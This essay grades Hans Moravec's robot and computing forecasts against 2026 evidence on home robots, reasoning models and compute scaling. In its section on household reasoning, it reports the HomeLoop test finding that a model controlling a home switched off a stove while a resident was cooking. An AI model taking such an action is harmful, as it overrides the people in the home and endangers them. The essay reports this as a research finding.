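In 2003 Moravec thought robot football was probably the best display of coordinated, insectlike behaviour in robots. At the first RoboCup tournament, in 1997, finding the ball and pushing it in any direction was an achievement. Six years later the best teams of Sony's AIBO robot dogs could block intelligently and even pass. The organisers had made it easy for the robots to see by using a plain green pitch and a bright orange ball.

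### Driverless cars

Cars have progressed more than any other robot that works among the public. In 2004 the best entrant in an American military contest for driverless vehicles covered about seven miles of desert. In October 2005 several finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 several drove for half a day in simulated city traffic. Moravec cited the 2005 and 2007 results as signs that his forecast was on track.

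In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix. Moravec had written in a 2003 article that he expected a universal robot in 2020. By late 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 cars in several American cities. The cars meet situations every day that no programmer listed, and they handle almost all of them.

A taxi does only one chore, though, and Waymo prepares detailed maps of a city before its cars carry passengers there. The cars can also send requests for advice to a remote worker when a situation is unclear. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. So many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that the workers fell behind, and some cars stopped in the road. Moravec's six-month test measures how long a robot can go before someone has to step in, which is hard for outsiders to determine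 when a fleet has remote workers.

### Robots in strangers' homes

The best published test of the lizard criterion comes from Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026 it reported on trials in which robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots completed 56 per cent of the trials, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. It also counted a trial as a failure if someone had to intervene for safety (*Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, 2026).

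The same trial also tested a version of Figure's program that had not learned from recordings of people, and it scored only 9 per cent. Figure is now paying people to film themselves doing chores and plans to spend a billion dollars on this over a year, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*.

These results are good by the standards of a few years ago but still far from meeting Moravec's test. A robot that did ten chores a day at this rate would fail at four or five of them. The company ran the trial itself and chose the tasks. Moravec's list of simple chores was much longer, and included taking inventory, fetching and delivering things, guarding the house and mowing the lawn.

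The Norwegian-American company 1X already sells a humanoid for the home, NEO, for $20,000, as Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) reports, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset does much of the work. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, 1X offers to have an expert remotely supervise chores that NEO cannot yet do alone, and an assessment in MIT Technology Review found that the robot needs an operator for most tasks. Companies that sell consumer humanoids have not disclosed how many they have shipped.

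NEO's body is less of a problem. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands that move by artificial tendons, sense touch and control their grip, and concludes that NEO lacks reliable autonomy. Moravec likewise wrote in 1999 that mechanical arms good enough for manual work already existed and that the artificial brain was the missing part.

Remote control also makes videos a poor guide to progress. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from robot makers. None said that a person was in control, and three, all from Figure, said that the robot was acting by itself. One was partly labelled, five gave no indication either way, and the last, from 1X, had no captions to check.

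Tests in simulated homes show how much a familiar setting helps. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested AI models on running a household robot together with the home's connected devices. Gemma, a small open model from Google, passed 60 per cent of a set of tasks in the main house and 42 per cent of the same tasks across ten other houses. The researchers had left out tasks that their scripted program could not complete, so impossible tasks did not cause the drop.

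Robots are much more reliable when they do one job in one place. The French company Gobano Robotics built a robot that folds white towels in an industrial laundry. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that it worked an 18-hour shift with a success rate of 99.5 per cent, at 68 per cent of a human worker's speed. Gobano emphasises that the robot detects and corrects its own mistakes without help, but it still got one towel in 200 wrong. Six months of daily work would require about 180 such shifts.

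董 reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年* that the Chinese company AgiBot claims a 99.99 per cent success rate on an electronics production line. A robot that repeats an action once a minute would then fail about once in a week of continuous work. Whether a factory would accept that rate depends on how long each failure holds up the line.

General control programs are meant to close the gap between the towel folder and the universal robot. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, trains neural networks that can control many kinds of robot. In 2025 one of these networks, π0.5, controlled robots that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt its latest models. A customer uploads recordings of the task, and the service trains the model on them.

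A robot that runs a general model resembles Moravec's idea of one machine with many programs. But a business that wants a new skill from a robot in 2026 usually has to collect training examples instead of buying a finished program, though it needs far fewer than it would without the general model.

Industry forecasts put the lizard robot a few years away. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several speakers gave two to five years for a robot that follows open-ended instructions and does everyday tasks out of the box. AgiBot's Yao Maoqing thought this might take 100 million hours of recorded experience and would mean success at common tasks 70 to 80 per cent of the time. If they are right, the robot will arrive between 2028 and 2031, about twenty years after Moravec's first date, and even at 80 per cent it would fall far short of his six-month standard. In *Building Trustworthy Household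 Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) assume that robots will keep failing at unfamiliar tasks, and argue that makers should therefore ensure they fail safely.

### Learning and rehearsal came early

In Moravec's plan, the lizard robot would do most chores from fixed programs and only its successor would learn, but his own robots already used learning. Between 1999 and 2003 he improved his mapping program by having it learn how much weight to give its camera data. The program built a trial map and projected the camera pictures onto it from several positions. If the map was right, each occupied spot received nearly the same colour from every view, so the program adjusted its settings to make the colours agree. Seegrid's tuggers used a model trained in advance on example routes.

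Later robots depend much more on learning. Figure's robots could hardly have done their three chores without learning from recordings. Real robots have also learned from reward, the method closest to the mouse robot's pain and pleasure modules. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence had robots practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and trained the network that controls them on their successes, their failures and people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures.

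The mouse robot's way of learning works, and it came only about five years late on the original schedule, but the robot that was supposed to learn this way has not arrived. Moravec pictured an owner training a household machine by telling it "good" or "bad". Engineers instead train today's robots with far more data than one household could provide, and then install the result.

Robots were rehearsing in simulation well before 2030, Moravec's date for the monkey robot. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube by practising in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The real hand then solved the cube 60 per cent of the time from moderately scrambled positions and 20 per cent from the hardest ones. The training covered only the finger movements. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, since that is easy for a computer.

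Moravec wanted the robot itself to rehearse, in a copy of its owner's kitchen. Some newer programs come nearer to that by predicting what different actions would lead to and choosing among them. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) describes one for simulated kitchens and gives the results of an official re-test, with 30 attempts at each task:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Move an object from the sink to the counter | 97% |
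| Open a drawer | 73% |
| Find the way around the kitchen | 27% |
| Load the dishwasher | 23% |
| Turn off the stove | 13% |
| Get toasted bread | 0% |

This program's method puts it with the monkey robot, but it can't do the lizard robot's chores. Another program does better on some long tasks in the same simulator. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), its best version sorted bottles for recycling in 87 per cent of attempts. Its failures on other tasks were often clumsy, such as dropping a bowl just before it reached the microwave or turning on the wrong burner. More rehearsal might fix these, but Moravec assumed that a robot would be able to handle a bowl before it had any rehearsal.

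### Reasoning came first

Moravec expected robots to be able to abstract and generalise only when they reached the human level in 2040, after they could already cook, tidy and explain actions such as putting candles on the table. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than 160 years.

Moravec knew computers could already reason in narrow fields, but he thought reasoning about the everyday world would need a robot's simulator to connect symbols with real things. Language models learned most of that connection from text. Any leading model can explain why the broken bicycle in his example doesn't need antibiotics.

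Moravec was surprised when machines based on Geoffrey Hinton's ideas passed the Turing test, seemingly overnight. In that test, a machine has to hold a conversation as a person would. Hinton had developed neural networks on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but according to Huxiu, Moravec thought they imitated a structure that nobody understood. He compared them to the bamboo control towers of a cargo cult, which look like real towers but bring no planes.

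One remaining weakness of these models is visual perception, as Moravec would have predicted. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

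The 73 per cent comes from an exam that the researchers built from questions some model had already got wrong, so the mistakes are concentrated where models are weak. It doesn't measure how often models misread an ordinary picture, and on a single try the best ones rarely erred. Still, AI can prove a famous theorem while leading models misread some pictures that people find easy. This fits Moravec's paradox well but his sequence of robots badly, because he had put reliable perception in the first generation and powerful reasoning in the fourth.

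Reasoning about a household is less advanced than reasoning about mathematics. In the *HomeLoop* tests, Gemma, a small model, made no forbidden interventions in the main house, but it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tried that task. A stronger model might do better. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that much of what NEO's remote operators supply is this kind of judgement, such as deciding where things belong, what order to work in and whether the result is good enough. An advocate of Moravec's order could say that this is the reasoning Moravec meant, and that it is coming last.

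With that reply, part of Moravec's scheme still stands, but engineers are now working in the opposite order. Moravec expected them to build robots that could move competently and then add reasoning. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, uses one model to reason about an instruction and plan the steps, and a second to turn each step into movement. The planning model was developed from a family of chatbots that could already reason and answer many questions about kitchens before Google connected them to a robot.

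### How others have graded the forecasts

Published assessments of Moravec mostly concern his computing forecasts. Gwern calls "remarkably accurate" the 1988 forecast that $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a human brain's by about 2030. But he also asks whether language models, which write and reason well "while remaining physically incompetent", undermine the rest. Moravec himself said in 2026 that AI is broadly on course, which also fits AI better than it fits robots.

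In January 2018 Brooks, who had built the insectlike robots that Moravec criticised, published his own dated predictions to counter what he saw as "irrational exuberance", and promised to grade them every New Year's Day for 32 years (Brooks 2020, *Predictions Scorecard 2020 January 01*). He predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home would not exist in a laboratory before 2026 or be affordable before 2035. He thought a robot that seemed as intelligent and attentive as a dog would not appear before 2048, nearly thirty years after Moravec's first date for a mouse-level robot.

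Brooks's caution about home robots has held up much better than Moravec's optimism. But in mid-2026 Brooks (2026) dropped his long tables of predictions, partly because few dated events were left and partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected eight years earlier.

Gwern also asks where GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would fit among the four generations. Its computing power would be near the mouse's, since producing one word a second takes roughly 350 billion operations per second, or 350,000 MIPS. Its abilities don't match any of the generations, because it could write a passable recipe for beef Stroganoff, which Moravec's lizard robot would have needed a programmer to supply, but could not physically find the ingredients.

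## Does enough computing power bring the matching intelligence?

Moravec did not think that a fast computer would become intelligent by itself. Somebody had to supply the software, and he expected that to happen fairly soon after researchers had the power to run it. His argument is spread over papers and replies from 1998 and 1999, and it comes down to four premises:

- A computer can do anything a brain does.
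- AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers.
- Once the power is there, engineers will find the software by trial and error, as evolution did.
- Nobody will use that much power for AI until it is cheap.

Moravec argued that a computer can do what a brain does because everything living things do follows from physical law, and computers can simulate physical law. He knew of no good evidence against either claim. The best-known doubter was the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that mathematical understanding goes beyond any computation.

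### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's main evidence that computing power determines how fast AI progresses comes from 1960 to 1990. Computers in general improved during those years, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

| Period | Typical computer for AI | Price | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a supercomputer | Under 1 |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Under 1 |
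| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1994 | | | 30 |
| 1998 | | | 500 |

Moravec blamed limited funding and many researchers' lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. The first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed their backers by 1960, and only the shock of Sputnik kept American funds coming. Military support fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended. Funding recovered a little in the 1980s, but more groups were sharing it.

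When faster machines reached AI laboratories in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have needed almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

Chess is a useful comparison because its programs never went through the standstill in computing power. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. The programs' rating rose steadily from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to more than 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Moravec credited the rest of the improvement to a handful of good ideas.

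Chess programs improved for forty years as their computing power grew, while fields without that growth did not. This suggests that more power helps, but chess is an unusually tidy problem. A program needs to know little beyond the rules, and more speed lets it look further ahead.

### Was the shortage one of computing or of knowledge?

Hanson objected to Moravec's use of chess, image analysis and speech recognition as examples. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought the work needed more computing power than they had. They chose problems where they thought the main obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge. If they were right, Hanson argued, Moravec had picked the fields most likely to fit his theory, and there was no reason to expect faster computers to speed up progress in the others.

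Moravec replied that those researchers had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of human thought, when the unconscious rest needs enormous amounts of computing and knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec didn't quite answer, but he expected bigger systems to need much more experimentation and data gathering, and he hoped that a robot industry would pay for it.

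Computing turned out to be the way to give machines knowledge that people had already written down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that developers of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a program to predict a very large body of data. Nobody had to encode the facts one by one, as Hanson's knowledge-minded colleagues had expected to do.

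But Hanson's distinction still holds for robots, because that method needs data. The internet supplied the text, but there is no comparable store of recorded housework, so Figure is paying people to film themselves doing chores.

### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

Hanson also asked whether Moravec would support a policy that follows from his theory. If progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a government could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

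Moravec estimated that taking the equipment from 99 per cent of AI laboratories and giving it to the remaining 1 per cent would multiply their computing power by 100, equivalent to about seven years of progress. He added that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that the remaining laboratories would still be better off.

In the model, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Full human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings.

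| Researchers | Computing for each | Full AI possible in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One workstation's worth | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | Year 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | Year 14 |

The computing budget is $100 million a year in every row. Moravec did not add the saved salaries to this budget, but doing so would bring each date forward by about a year at most.

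Moravec did not believe the table's bottom row. A thousand researchers would have 20,000 working years before the hardware is ready, while ten would have 140. He thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This concession matters because the table's dates are for when the hardware would be ready, and the model doesn't estimate when the researchers would be.

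Hanson called Moravec's account the start of a model. To finish it, Moravec would have to say how many trials AI needs, what each one costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the power of their computers. Economists call this last relationship a production function.

AI forecasters now use one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes this version from Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies the pace of AI research:

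software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Research computing is the computing power a company uses to test ideas, and labour can come from people or from AI. Doubling only the computing makes progress 37 per cent faster, doubling only the labour makes it 46 per cent faster, and doubling both doubles the rate.

With this formula, Moravec's ten researchers would work at about 8 per cent of the speed of the thousand, since both groups have the same total computing. They would need 14 years to achieve what the thousand achieve in 13 months. The exponents are a modelling choice meant for AI companies of the 2020s, not university laboratories in 1998. Still, unless labour hardly matters, firing most of the researchers is a bad plan, and computing power can't alone determine how fast research advances.

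### Better computers or better methods?

Chess also lets us separate the effects of software and hardware, because old programs still run. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. A team with modern software could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the computing, and a team with modern hardware could have won for much less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing.

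By that measure, hardware contributed far more than software. But Christiano noticed that software contributed more if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015. The old methods barely improve on faster machines, so no affordable amount of hardware would bring them to that level.

The answer is less clear for language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, tested on its own unpublished code, and the evaluation organisation METR fitted a trend to them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

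The jump could be due to computing, methods or both. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had spare computing power to use on the result. This would explain the jump without a sudden discovery, but it would also make it almost impossible to tell how much computing and methods each contributed.

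Pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but the models became much more capable, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which has about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

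This favours methods less clearly than it first appears to, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing, and loss figures leave that stage out, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* finds that heavier reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning and more computing for each answer all arrived within the same few months. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent speed-up may have come from companies rapidly increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning until it approached the amount they use for pretraining.

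A comparison between companies suggests a somewhat larger role for methods. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later. Anthropic was presumably adding computers throughout, so if he is right, the computers alone did not produce the speedup.

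The other explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that AI had begun to do much of the research. METR investigated this with access to the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. He argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing for their experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half.

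Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that extra research labour had made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of computing. He doesn't mention Moravec, but the finding bears on Moravec's premise because it counts against the strict view that computing sets the pace whatever researchers do. Davidson thinks a shortage could still appear later. The extra labour also came largely from AI, which runs on computers, so the separate expenses for researchers and computers in Moravec's model are becoming one.

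The strongest argument for Moravec's view is that many methods work only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves a tenth of the computing in a small training run but makes a large run four times as efficient. Researchers with small computers would test it, see almost no benefit and abandon it. Neural networks for computer vision are a real example. They became practical only with graphics processors, so a laboratory with 1 MIPS could have had the right idea without being able to tell.

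### Can engineers repeat evolution's search?

Moravec expected the software to be developed because evolution had already produced it by blind trial and error. He estimated that natural intelligence took at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments, counting every animal that failed.

The neural-network researcher Włodzisław Duch was surprised at so much emphasis on speed. He recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, which advertised how many logical steps its computers would perform each second but produced little. Duch wrote that speed was necessary, but that a machine also needed the right structure. That structure is simple for chess, while everyday thinking needs ways to represent time, space and common sense, and perhaps a body.

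Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. By his estimate, a human brain is only 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while the computers of the 1-MIPS years were a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. This is a good explanation of why AI had failed until then, but it doesn't show that the right amount of computing power would make it succeed, which was Duch's point. An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a person's, so size does not determine what a brain can do.

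The evolutionary argument also assumes that engineers can search much more efficiently than evolution did. For Moravec's thousand researchers to run 10¹⁸ experiments in 20 years, each would have to complete 50 trillion a year. Moravec expected them to need far fewer, since they can plan their experiments and cheat "by occasionally peeking at the biological answers".

How much computing the search takes is a separate matter from how much the finished program needs, and it is far less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains how Cotra tried to estimate it in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. At one extreme, an AI might learn as much as a child does from 10²⁴ calculations, the brain's speed multiplied by the length of a childhood. At the other, it might have to repeat all the computing done by every nervous system in evolution:

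10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ calculations a second = 10⁴¹ calculations

These differ by a factor of 10^17. Moravec's 100 million MIPS estimates the computing power needed to run the program, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

Moravec foresaw that training a robot and running it would need different machines, with the factory's computer perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's. Companies now build language models in much this way. *Biological Anchors* notes that training GPT-3 on the sort of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years, whereas supercomputers did it in months. The supercomputers were therefore between a hundred and a few thousand times as powerful, so his guess was about right.

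For a human-level robot, the factory computer that teaches it would need 100 billion MIPS, or 10¹⁷ calculations a second. A Japanese supercomputer had reached that speed by the time *Biological Anchors* appeared. Moravec based his dates for human-level machines on the price of the robot's own, smaller computer, but never gave a date for the factory computer.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

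Yudkowsky thinks figures from biology are useless for predicting when AI will arrive. In his imaginary conversation with Moravec, he says the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the available computing, but nobody can graph the knowledge or the computing needed at each level of it.

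He gives energy as an example. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that computers and brains differ as much in how they use calculations as in how they use energy, so comparing the number of calculations is no better for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

Yudkowsky also thinks a well-designed mind could need much less computing than a brain. Neurons are slow, so a brain can do only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise something. It compensates by doing many things at once. A fast computer can imitate that by doing the same things in turn, but a brain cannot do a billion steps in sequence. Yudkowsky adds that if matching the hardware were enough, supercomputers should be better at spider-like vision and movement.

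The comparison with energy goes a little too far. Moravec had one measured conversion between brains and computers, the hundred instructions that a program needs to find an edge as the retina does, and nobody has a similar measurement for watts. But programmers already knew how to detect edges, so his measurement doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, which is about tasks they didn't know how to program.

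Yudkowsky imagines Moravec replying that a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would shift the predicted date by only ten years, because computers improve so quickly. That was reasonable while computing power doubled every year. At the rate Epoch AI measured for graphics chips after 2006, a thousandfold improvement takes about 25 years, so errors in the estimate shift the date by more than Moravec expected.

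Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, defended Moravec in the comments. He wrote that computing power for AI had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. In tests that combine old and new software with old and new hardware, hardware also tends to account for more of the improvement. If so, forecasters should focus on the input that has changed most. Shulman admitted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts. But an AI boom that used huge amounts of computing was happening within roughly the range of computing power Moravec had expected, and Shulman thought this was a good result for such a hard problem.

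The mathematician and AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that hardware deserved so much credit. She asked whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that rearranged its users' sentences, would have matched GPT-3 on a big enough computer. Mark Xu, another AI researcher, answered that more computing helps each method within a certain range but hardly helps beyond it. New methods matter mainly because they extend the range. This explains Christiano's chess results. It also means the two sides can both be partly right, since computing accounts for most of the progress, but only while people keep finding methods that can use it.

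Jacob Cannell, who also accused Yudkowsky of caricaturing Moravec, agreed with Shulman about hardware but drew a different conclusion. He argued that computers had roughly caught up with the brain, or soon would, so most of the remaining uncertainty was about software. In his view, the important software discoveries change how fast performance improves as computing power grows, and they come at irregular intervals.

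Shulman's evidence explains past progress better than it predicts the timing of future progress. It supports a forecast that AI will improve a great deal once computing power passes a certain range, but Yudkowsky is right that it can't be used to determine the year. The record of Cotra's report, which also started from the brain's computing power, is consistent with this. The notes to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) call the report "incredibly prescient" in many ways and credit it with predicting the AI boom. The report's middle estimate for when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution was 2052.

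### Who would pay for a supercomputer?

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers would be powerful enough for a human mind by about 2008, but he expected nobody to use them for that purpose. David Villa, another commenter on the 1998 paper, couldn't see why not. He argued that twenty million dollars was little compared with the price of a physics experiment, and that success would show doubters such as Penrose that human-level AI was possible. He thought a few tens of millions more might produce a machine cleverer than people, which could then design cheaper ones.

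Moravec answered that a crash project would cost hundreds of millions at least, and that the people who controlled such sums expected nothing to come from AI. Nuclear physics had been equally obscure before the atomic bomb. He preferred to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" rather than campaign for a project that might save a few years. He hoped that a mass market for robots would eventually attract more money than any government would spend.

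Companies started paying for large AI computations long before a human-level computer cost $1,000. According to *Biological Anchors*, the most expensive training run up to 2020 cost more than $1 million and produced AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* reports that by 2026 companies were building data centres that draw a gigawatt for a single AI developer. A gigawatt is as much power as 50 million human brains use.

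Customers pay for much of this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at eight times a year in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing. Moravec had predicted a similar spiral, though he expected it to start with robot vacuum cleaners.

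Moravec mistakenly pictured a supercomputer as one artificial person competing with a salaried human. A company trains a model once and can run any number of copies, so millions of customers share the training cost. Moravec knew that software could be copied, and in the same 1998 paper he described speech-recognition programs that took months or years to train, after which every customer's copy was "born" fully educated. If he had applied this to human-level AI, he would have had no reason to expect it to wait for the $1,000 machine.

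Without the premise, Moravec's theory predicts earlier dates, at least for software that doesn't need a body, which is where AI has advanced faster than he predicted. A robot still has to carry its computer or stay connected to one, and each robot needs its own motors and hands, so cost is still a better explanation for delays in robots than in software.

### The test of 1999

Moravec's test, in *Scientific American*, was whether robots would still lack some particular skill once their computers matched the whole brain's power. If they did, scientists could try to isolate the ability that brains have and computers don't.

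Cheap computers have had enough speed for Moravec's lizard level since 2003 and enough memory since the 2010s, but robots still can't do the range of chores he matched to that level. On a literal reading, the evidence has been against his claim for more than ten years.

But Moravec set no time limit, and robots seem to be slowly getting better at the chores. Training on recordings of people raised the success rate of Figure's robots from 9 to 56 per cent. If computers lacked some basic ability that brains have, more recordings should not have helped so much. The result suggests that the robots lacked experience, though their success rate could still level off well below what a household needs.

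Insects are a weaker test than they seem. Cheap computers passed Moravec's estimate of 10 MIPS for insects around 1991, and no machine does everything a housefly does. But hardly anyone has tried to build one, so its absence doesn't show that computing power is not enough.

Moravec's idea has barely been tested at the human level, because a graphics card with enough computing power went on sale only in 2025 and still has a tiny fraction of the memory needed. In 1998 Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape, with computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands and chess in the foothills, while movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the high peaks that the water would reach last. Computers can now pass for people in conversation, but robots still drop bowls. Computing power therefore can't be the whole explanation, since its growth has brought one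 of these difficult skills and not another. The clearest evidence against Moravec would be a skill, perhaps the reliable handling of unfamiliar objects, that stopped improving while robots kept getting more computing power and practice.

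## How did amounts of computing become names for grades of intelligence?

In July 1991 Moravec wrote that the computers in the best robots were "just powerful enough to simulate the nervous system of an insect". In December 1999 he promised universal robots with "lizardlike 5,000-MIPS minds", and in a talk ten months later he expected robots to clean floors "with guppylike intelligence". All three phrases rest mainly on an estimate of computing power, but the later two use the animal to describe the robot's mind instead of its computer. Someone who read only those two could take them as claims about how clever the robots would be.

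### From computer power to minds

Moravec's 1998 paper says that a 100-MIPS robot such as Navlab "has mental power similar to a 100,000-neuron housefly". If "mental power" means instructions per second, the comparison follows from his conversion rates. If it means ability, the comparison is wrong, because Navlab could keep to a lane, which a housefly can't do, but couldn't find food.

Two texts from 2000 show how easily a comparison of performance became a comparison of computing power. In the October talk, Moravec judged the performance of corridor-mapping robots from about 1990 comparable to that of the tiniest fish. In a December essay, he wrote that 10-MIPS processors gave such robots "brainpower like the tiniest fish".

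Moravec's wording changed unevenly. In 1991 he already thought that robots with a good simulator "may be as smart as monkeys". In 2003 he kept to the cautious "within reach" in the caption to his chart, but the article's main text again referred to lizardlike minds. A year later he said Seegrid's computers had "about the brainpower of a guppy by my numbers", the most careful of the short versions.

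Some of Moravec's comparisons had little to do with MIPS. In his encyclopaedia article, he credited the Roomba with "a fraction of the wits of a beetle" because of the way it covered a room. He was judging its behaviour, but a reader who knew his charts could easily have mistaken the phrase for a hardware rating.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Lizardlike 5,000-MIPS minds" can mean that the robot's computer has as much computing power as a lizard's brain (hardware equivalence), that the robot can do what a lizard does (behavioural equivalence), or that it has a lizard's grade of general intelligence. A robot with that grade of intelligence would cope about as well as a lizard with whatever came up, including problems nobody had prepared it for.

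Moravec's proposed lizard robot resembles a lizard only in computing power. It was to do human jobs such as cooking meals and taking inventory, and it would fail at anything its program didn't cover, whereas real lizards can learn. He seems to have used "lizardlike" to mean competent and inflexible, as well as having a lizard's computing power.

The claims come apart in other cases too:

| Machine | Computing power | What it can do | General intelligence |
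|---|---|---|---|
| Idle desktop computer | 100,000 MIPS, the mouse level | Nothing a mouse does | None |
| Deep Blue | 3 million MIPS for chess, 1,000 for anything else | Beat the world chess champion | None |
| Language model | Depends on how fast it writes | Proves theorems, can't tidy a room | Disputed |

Desktop computers reached the mouse level of Moravec's ranking around 2010, but that much computing power did not give them a mouse's abilities. A computer needs a program to do even one thing a mouse can do, such as finding its way home, and nobody has written a program that does everything a mouse does.

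On Moravec's ranking, Deep Blue had three fifths of a monkey's computing power for chess and a guppy's for everything else. Monkeys don't play chess, so the higher rating doesn't describe any ability that monkeys have.

The higher rating can also change, because Moravec rated everything by the smallest universal computer that could mimic it. If a programmer finds a more efficient way to play equally good chess, a smaller computer would be enough, and Deep Blue's rating should fall even though Deep Blue hasn't changed. The ratings of the lizard and the mouse likewise depend on how well people can program as well as on the animals.

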